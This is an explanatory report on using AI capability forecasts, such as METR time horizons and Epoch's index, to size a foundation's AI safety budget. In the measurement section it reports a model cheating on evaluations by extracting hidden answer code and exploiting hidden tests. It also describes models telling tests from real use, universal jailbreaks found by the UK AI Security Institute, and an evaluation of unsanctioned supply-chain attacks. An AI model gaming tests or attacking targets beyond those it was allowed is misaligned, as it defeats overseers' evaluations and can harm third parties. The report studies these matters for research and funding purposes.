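# Using AI capability forecasts to decide how much to spend on safety

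## The decision and the steps from capability to budget

AI safety spending is the money that foundations, governments and AI companies put into preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of these harms, such as fraud and cyberattacks, already happen. Others, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help or a loss of human control over AI, have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from a historical record. But people can observe how capable AI systems are and how fast that is changing. A capability forecast extends those observations into the future, and many funders use such forecasts to guide how much they spend on safety, and when.

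There is a decent reason to use capability forecasts when setting safety budgets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities improve quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A forecast seems to offer policymakers a way to act before the harm appears. Whether it is good enough for that depends on how many further judgements are needed to get from a capability measurement to a budget.

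### A foundation with $1 billion

The trustees of a hypothetical US private foundation with a $1 billion endowment are setting this year's AI safety budget. Staff have proposed $2 million, $20 million and $100 million, and the trustees have a chart on which AI progress looks faster than it did a year ago. Can they choose between the proposals by looking at the chart?

Tax law gives the foundation limited help in setting its budget. The IRS sets a private foundation's minimum investment return at 5% of its assets net of debt, so this foundation has to pay out about $50 million a year, subject to some adjustments. Under the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that pays out too little owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it has not caught up within 90 days of being notified. The rule is meant to stop foundations from taking in gifts, investing them and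 never spending anything on charity, according to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*.

But the $50 million covers every cause the foundation supports. The foundation could meet the requirement with malaria nets and scholarships and give nothing to AI safety. It could also spend well above $50 million and count the excess towards its requirements for the next five years. Holding money back is harder, because a foundation may set funds aside only for certain major projects and for up to 60 months. So the tax code slightly favors spending sooner, for reasons unrelated to AI.

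A good part of the money would go to technical research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend and catching them when they don't. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, mentions $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The Resolution grant alone is more than three years of this foundation's entire minimum payout.

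Evaluation means testing and tracking what AI systems can do. Coefficient Giving is paying $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress. Evaluation overlaps with policy work, which covers the rules and institutions that govern AI. Founders Pledge, which made five grants in this area in the first half of 2026, says regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but not yet the means to test for the right risks.

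Security work protects AI systems against theft and tampering, and protects everyone else against attacks that AI makes easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 groups that share a little over $5 million, including a California Institute of Technology project to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins. The average is less than half a million dollars per group, so the proposed $2 million could fund about four grants of that size. Money can also bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

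### Five links between the forecast and the budget

The trustees' chart is about what AI systems can do. Their budget is in dollars. To get from one to the other they have to answer five questions, and each answer feeds the next:

1. Indicator: what can AI systems do now, and how fast is that changing?
2. Date: when will they reach a level that matters?
3. Harm: how probable is serious harm at that level, and how severe would it be?
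4. Removable share: how much of that harm can money prevent?
5. Amount and timing: how much should this funder spend, and in which years?

A capability indicator is a measurement such as a benchmark score or the length of task that an AI system can complete. These measurements can themselves be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged" because systems succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, so the score depends on which tasks the testers picked. They also report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

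Turning the indicator into a date requires deciding which level of AI matters. Funders often use transformative AI, a term Karnofsky introduced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. That bar is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death or either world war. (Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.) No benchmark specifies the score at which AI becomes transformative, so someone has to guess where on the trend line that point would fall.

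The answer to the date question should be a probability distribution, which people in the field call a timeline. A funder can do far more with "a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060" than with the single guess "transformative AI in 2035". These distributions are wide for good reason. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes uncertain timelines one of its core assumptions because existing forecasts disagree widely and forecasting any technology is hard.

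Up to this point a capability forecast is doing the work that forecasters built it for. It does much less at the next link.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-100,000 chance of one that kills a million both give ten expected deaths. Regulators often want to treat those two cases differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that official limits on fatalities usually pair several levels of severity with several probabilities instead of using a single product of the two. They also found that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

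The most severe outcomes fall under existential risk, which is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks*, and philosophers still argue over it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and discusses, among other things, whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value.

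The probability of a catastrophe can change greatly depending on how severe an event must be to count. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. The first estimate is 50 times the second because it requires much less destruction. A trustee who asks for "the risk from AI" without specifying a severity could get answers that differ just as much.

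Ord estimates a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, which gives a total risk of 10%. Forecasts based on measured progress in capabilities help estimate the 50%. The 20% depends on things that capability trends don't measure: whether developers can control such systems, whether they take care, and what people do with the technology.

Funders who go straight from the indicator to the harm are using capability as a proxy, something measured in place of a quantity that is harder to measure. Someone buying a used car likewise checks the mileage because wear is hard to see. Mileage usually works tolerably well, but 40,000 miles of towing a caravan over mountain roads can wear out a car more than 80,000 miles of motorway driving, and the odometer can't show the difference. Koessler and colleagues rate AI capability as an "imperfect proxy"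 for risk, and the computing power used to train a model as a "very imperfect" one.

The share of the risk that spending can remove poses an even greater problem, because a large risk that money cannot reduce justifies no spending. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we don't, and claim that the programme would prevent such a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. In their judgement, 0.5 points is a better estimate. That is five times as large, and a capability forecast does not help to choose between the two figures.

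For a single foundation, the relevant share is smaller still, because it includes only what the foundation's money adds to everyone else's. The expected 2026 totals in one edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who gives money in the field, add up to roughly $1.8 billion. Manifund, the grant platform that hosts a newer edition, warns that the numbers are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. If the total is right, a $20 million budget would be about 1% of it. That budget might have less than 1% of the effect if larger funders have already paid for the best projects, or a good deal more if they have overlooked some good ones.

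The last step, deciding how much to spend and when, depends on the trustees' own values and circumstances. They have to weigh AI safety against causes such as malaria nets. They also need people who can find good projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by staff at Coefficient Giving, reports that filling gaps where nobody submits a good application takes far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking.

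The uncertainty grows when the estimates are multiplied together. In a made-up example for the $20 million proposal, the trustees put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 30% to 70%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 2% to 50%. They think $20 million would remove between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of that risk. Multiplying the three high estimates gives the largest plausible benefit, which is nearly 6,000 times the smallest, found by multiplying the three low ones.

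Even if a perfect forecast showed that transformative AI will arrive within the twenty years, the spread would fall only to a factor of 2,500, which is still far too wide for choosing between $2 million and $100 million. If the forecast showed that it will not arrive, the benefit within that period would be zero. A date forecast can therefore settle these trustees' budget only by ruling out arrival within the twenty years. Trustees with much firmer views about harm and removable share would get more out of the forecast.

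The calculation also treats the links as independent, which they probably aren't. If AI arrives sooner, developers have less time to prepare, so the probability of harm may go up while the share that money can remove goes down. The budget could then rise or fall.

### How much, how soon, and on what

How much to spend on safety, when to spend it and what to spend it on are separate choices, and a new forecast affects each differently. The claim "Timelines have shortened, so we should spend more on safety" combines them. Suppose the foundation had planned to spend $20 million a year for ten years. It could spend the same total (ignoring investment returns) sooner, at $40 million a year for five years. It could spend more on the same timetable, at $30 million a year for ten years. Or it could keep spending $20 million a year but move half of it from mathematical theory to monitoring tools for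 present-day systems.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and how much on influence. The funder's goal is to maximise the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) goes well. The result is a complete spending plan, which sets the total amount, its timing across the years, and its allocation between research and influence.

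A date forecast looks most useful for deciding when to spend, but even for that the trustees also need to estimate how much good the money would do in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, calls this leverage and separates it from the scenario's probability. Suppose the trustees give transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving within five years and a 60% chance of arriving later, and believe that a dollar aimed at the later case does twice as much good. Multiplying probability by leverage gives 1.2 for the later case and 0.4 for the early one, so a dollar aimed at the later case does more expected good. The early case would need a probability above two thirds to overtake it.

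Uncertainty about when a risk will arrive can be a reason to start work early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that earlier work is better, other things being equal, partly because of this uncertainty and partly because more people will probably work on these risks later. He treats the timing of different kinds of work separately from the choice of which risks to focus on.

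Of the budget decisions, how to divide the money may depend most directly on when transformative AI is expected. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be useful if transformative AI comes soon, because the systems that matter would then probably resemble today's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly distinguishes "anytime" mitigations, which developers can apply whenever they need them, from foundational work that could take many years but might eventually make AI much safer. Developers need some anytime mitigations ready in case timelines turn out short, whether the budget is $2 million or $100 million.

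How much to spend is the choice least directly tied to the forecast. Coefficient Giving, for example, is raising its safety grants steeply and has published its reasons. One is that transformative AI may come sooner than many experts had expected, but the head of the programme also writes that most of the work is "worth doing even under long timelines". Another is that a wave of new philanthropic money may reach the field, and organisations need time to hire and grow before they can use it well, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. That would be true whether transformative AI were five years away or thirty. One of the funder's teams is planning for transformative AI to arrive within the next few years, while its other AI teams divide the work by theme and hedge across timelines.

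## Turning capability measurements into dates

The trustees' chart may well be the one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It plots each model's release date against the length of task the model can complete. Many people now cite this chart when arguing about when powerful AI will arrive. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

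### How the indicators work

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. If several people finish a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the chance of success at each length.

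A model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

People often misread this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks results, explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything an office worker does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people it times start with no background on the project, like a new contractor.

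In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 have time horizons of under 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has one of 320 minutes. METR later estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, so it can't give a more exact figure for Mythos Preview.

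METR has since looked for harder tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on only five long, difficult tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that takes judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

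The other indicator that funders often see is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks by giving each model an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's predicted score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model that took none of the same tests, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

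On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, and Epoch rated GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, at 167. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Anthropic's newest Claude Fable on the index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Epoch estimates that frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

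Epoch AI finds that progress on several metrics clearly accelerated from 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes that figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own doubts, which are that the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers tasks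 that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Some signs of progress don't come from tests. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue went from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. These figures have the advantage of reflecting real use, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company can get, and the share of code can't rise above 100% however good the models become. Staff impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

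### From twelve hours to a working month

Suppose the trustees want to know when an AI will be able to do a month of a software engineer's work, about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, which takes log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

*Time Horizon 1.1* estimates the time horizon's doubling time as 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If growth continues from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in February 2028 at the slowest rate, June 2027 at the middle rate and January 2027 at the fastest.

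The ECI offers a rough cross-check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This is almost identical to METR's middle figure, but it's weak confirmation because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

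All three dates are for a model that fails half the time. That may be acceptable if someone can easily check the work and try again. For work that nobody checks, the trustees would want a higher success rate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. When METR first measured GPT-5, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is 16 hours or more, has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours on the version of METR's chart that Naam shows. That would have to double 5.4 times to reach a working month, which would take 16 to 35 months. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and the two trends have been very similar on METR's own tasks.

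They may not be similar in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raised the figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. For Google he gets about nine minutes. Horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

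Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has been growing far more slowly than METR's trend suggests. A quick calculation shows how this can happen while success rates roughly double. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes. The October curve crosses 50% at about 2 hours 10 minutes, but 80% at only about 16 minutes. The agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% marks lie well outside the range those points cover. Still, the trustees could see either fast progress or almost none at the same company over the same seven months, depending on the success rate they required.

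The table shows how many months it takes to reach 167 hours from each starting point.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours at 50%, METR's tasks (February 2026) | From 4 hours at 80%, METR's tasks (early 2026) | From 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's own work (October 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| 131 days | 16 | 23 | 40 |
| 196 days | 24 | 35 | 60 |

These dates range from January 2027 to October 2031. If Naam is right about slow growth in real work, even 60 months is too optimistic. He could be wrong, though, because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder jobs as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

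### Weak points in the measurements

METR has few long tasks, so its time horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its old suite of 170 tasks to the current one, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend got steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

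Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating those times as exact, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if METR's timed workers were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the trustees' date by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

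Cheating by models is a newer problem. METR (2026) started a time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it put an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR found that the measured horizon depends heavily on whether such runs are counted as successes, counted as failures or dropped from the data. A trustee who reads the horizon off a chart can't see that this choice was made.

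Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that even if every measurement were perfect, we would have no good unit for the vertical axis of a graph of AI capability. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a unit of capability that works like that. Benchmark scores can rank models but can't show that one improvement was twice as big as another, because a ten-point gain may reflect a large advance or just a cluster of similar questions that all became solvable at once.

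METR measures AI capability in hours of work, a unit that means something outside the test. But extending a straight line on its chart assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption against METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and climbs fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect the tasks rather than faster progress in AI.

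This matters for dates because a line that is straight on one axis can bend on another. If a horizon has doubled every year, from one hour to two to four, extending the line on METR's axis puts it at eight hours next year. But if the step from four to eight hours is twice as hard as the earlier steps, it will take two years, and you couldn't tell from the first three points. METR replies that an exponential fits the record up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend, and that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a decent reason to extend the line by a doubling or two, but a much weaker reason to extend it by nine, as the last column of the table does.

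*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* makes this point more generally. Evaluators infer a capability from a score, and the inference depends on assumptions that they often leave unstated. Psychologists who design tests for people have long had to state such assumptions explicitly.

### Forecasters who disagree

Professional forecasters can see all of these measurements and still disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

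The AI Futures Project forecasts mainly from coding ability. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by late 2026 AI models can complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they can complete tasks that take people more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, close to METR's middle figure.

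The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. Because that date is conditional, the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and an overall median some years later.

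Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines its AI milestones by tests. A "weakly general" AI has to pass four, including a conversation test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" has to pass harder tests, including assembling a model car from instructions. In late July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one. Much the same crowd was looking at the same evidence for both, so the choice of definition alone moves the Metaculus date by about four years.

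Definitions can't explain the whole gap. The forecasters also disagree about whether success on clean, checkable tasks carries over to the rest of the economy, and METR's chart can't settle that.

None of the AGI forecasts can be checked yet, but some of the same forecasters' shorter-range predictions can. *AI 2027* predicted that the best model would solve 85% of SWE-bench, a set of real coding problems, by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong forum thread, pointed out that the best score was 75%. It had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so progress had been roughly half as fast as predicted.

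Another commenter noticed that the scenario's curve had the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months late, though METR had changed its task suite in between, which may account for some of the jump. Giving up on the forecast in August 2025, when it looked badly wrong, would have been too hasty.

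Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has been off in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, perhaps with 8-hour horizons by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times at Anthropic. The comparison is a bit unfair to Greenblatt, because METR saw unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, one can argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace.

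The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This gives the trustees a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not a way to work out how much earlier, because experts who underestimate benchmark scores could still be right that high scores take a long time to change the world.

The trustees can draw a distribution with wide tails from this evidence. As an illustration, they might give an AI that does a month of real software work at 80% reliability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2036, with the remaining 20% for later or never. It could arrive early if METR's benchmark trends carry over to real work or the speedup at Anthropic continues, and late if Naam is right about real work or growth stalls.

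The distribution also helps them decide how to react to new measurements. Suppose METR reports that the doubling time is now 89 days instead of 131. That brings the date in the real-work column forward by 13 months, so the middle of the distribution should move earlier by up to a year. The late tail should barely move, because it comes mostly from doubts about whether METR's tasks resemble real work, and a faster doubling time on the same kind of task doesn't address those doubts. Transformative AI would need a separate, wider distribution, because no benchmark marks the point where it begins.

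## Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Even if the trustees' dates are exactly right, and by 2030 an AI system can do a month of software work at 80% reliability, they still won't know whether anyone will get hurt. The same system could patch hospital networks or break into them, and its time horizon would be the same in both cases.

### The other factors of harm

Serious harm can occur when someone uses a model to do damage, or when the model does something damaging that nobody asked for. OpenAI listed both possibilities when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. In either case, the amount of harm depends on five factors.

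| Factor | Question | How one might measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Can the model do the harmful thing? | Benchmarks, time horizons, simulated networks to break into |
| Propensity | How often does it do the harmful thing when it can? | Simulated tasks in which breaking the rules would help |
| Access | Who can use the model, and what can it connect to? | User numbers, network permissions, whether anyone can download it |
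| Safeguards | What stops an attempt? | Hours an expert needs to get round the model's refusals |
| Resilience | How much damage does a successful attempt do? | Time to detect a break-in, patch software or produce a vaccine |

The trustees' chart covers only the first row.

A made-up example shows how much factors other than capability can matter. Each year, 1,000 people try to use a certain model for a serious cyberattack. Its safeguards stop 99% of them, which leaves ten. The model is capable enough to get two of those ten into their targets, and defenders remove half of the intruders before they do much damage, which leaves one serious attack a year. A better model that doubles the success rate would raise that to two. If the company instead lets anyone download the original model and people strip out the safeguards, the number rises to 100, even though the model is no more capable than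 before.

The example overstates how well the safeguards work, because it holds the other numbers fixed while capability rises. A more capable model may attract more attackers, make worse attacks possible, or bypass the controls on its own. Capability therefore affects the other factors, but you can't calculate them from a capability score.

Safeguards also have their own trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading companies' models for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's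 AISI finds* reports that AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It also reports that robustness varied greatly, mostly with how much effort the company had put in, so two companies with equal benchmark scores could pose very different risks.

### Capability as an imperfect proxy

Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, but they don't want companies to stop using it. They consider it a proxy because many skills are dual-use. A model that helps scientists develop new medicines might also help terrorists develop new toxins. But capability leaves out how many people would misuse the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

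Risk is much harder to estimate than capability. The worst harms have no historical record, and nobody understands very well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A company would also have a reason to produce a low risk estimate if a high one could stop a release. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use rough risk estimates when deciding which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then to rely mainly on capability tests.

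This advice is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, but less helpful for a funder dividing up a budget. A funder can compare expected deaths from a pandemic with expected deaths from a cyberattack, but scores of 70% on a biology test and 70% on a hacking test don't show which risk is larger. A funder who reacts equally to both scores could spend too much on a small risk and too little on a large one.

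The size of the existing problem matters too. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be a much greater loss than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. If a test showed that a model makes some kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed, the trustees would still need to know how common and how deadly such attacks already are.

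### The laboratory trial

Biology offers an unusually direct test of capability scores as a proxy for risk, because researchers have measured both the scores and some of what people infer from them. By mid-2025, the best models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. That raised the worry that models would give novices substantial uplift, letting them do things they couldn't do with a search engine.

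*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers had picked for their biology scores. The models' safety filters were off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

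Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%). So did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that the models gave no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25, which the trial can't rule out.

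The forecasters clearly overestimated the success rate. If 27% had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. Laboratory work was much harder for beginners than people expected, with or without a model.

The models seem to have helped a little on the smaller steps. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

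The models' high scores may have translated into so little help for beginners because experts write the benchmark questions, in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For the genetic assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description.

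The trial is old for this field, since OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended. AISI's studies are more worrying. Transformer reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone, and that AISI found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the trial. The trial gives trustees deciding in late 2026 good reason not to infer uplift directly from a benchmark score, but it is weak evidence that today's models provide little uplift.

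### Skill and inclination

The biology trial concerned people using a model. The risk that a model itself will misbehave also depends on its propensity to do so, which a capability score leaves out. Two OpenAI models show how hard it is to separate propensity from skill.

GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took control of it in every completed run, and Sol failed every time.

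AISI also tested whether the models would attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The models were given simulated hacking challenges with a list of the machines they were allowed to attack. Each model read in its starting notes that its previous attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A model might then try a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in outside software that the target uses. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

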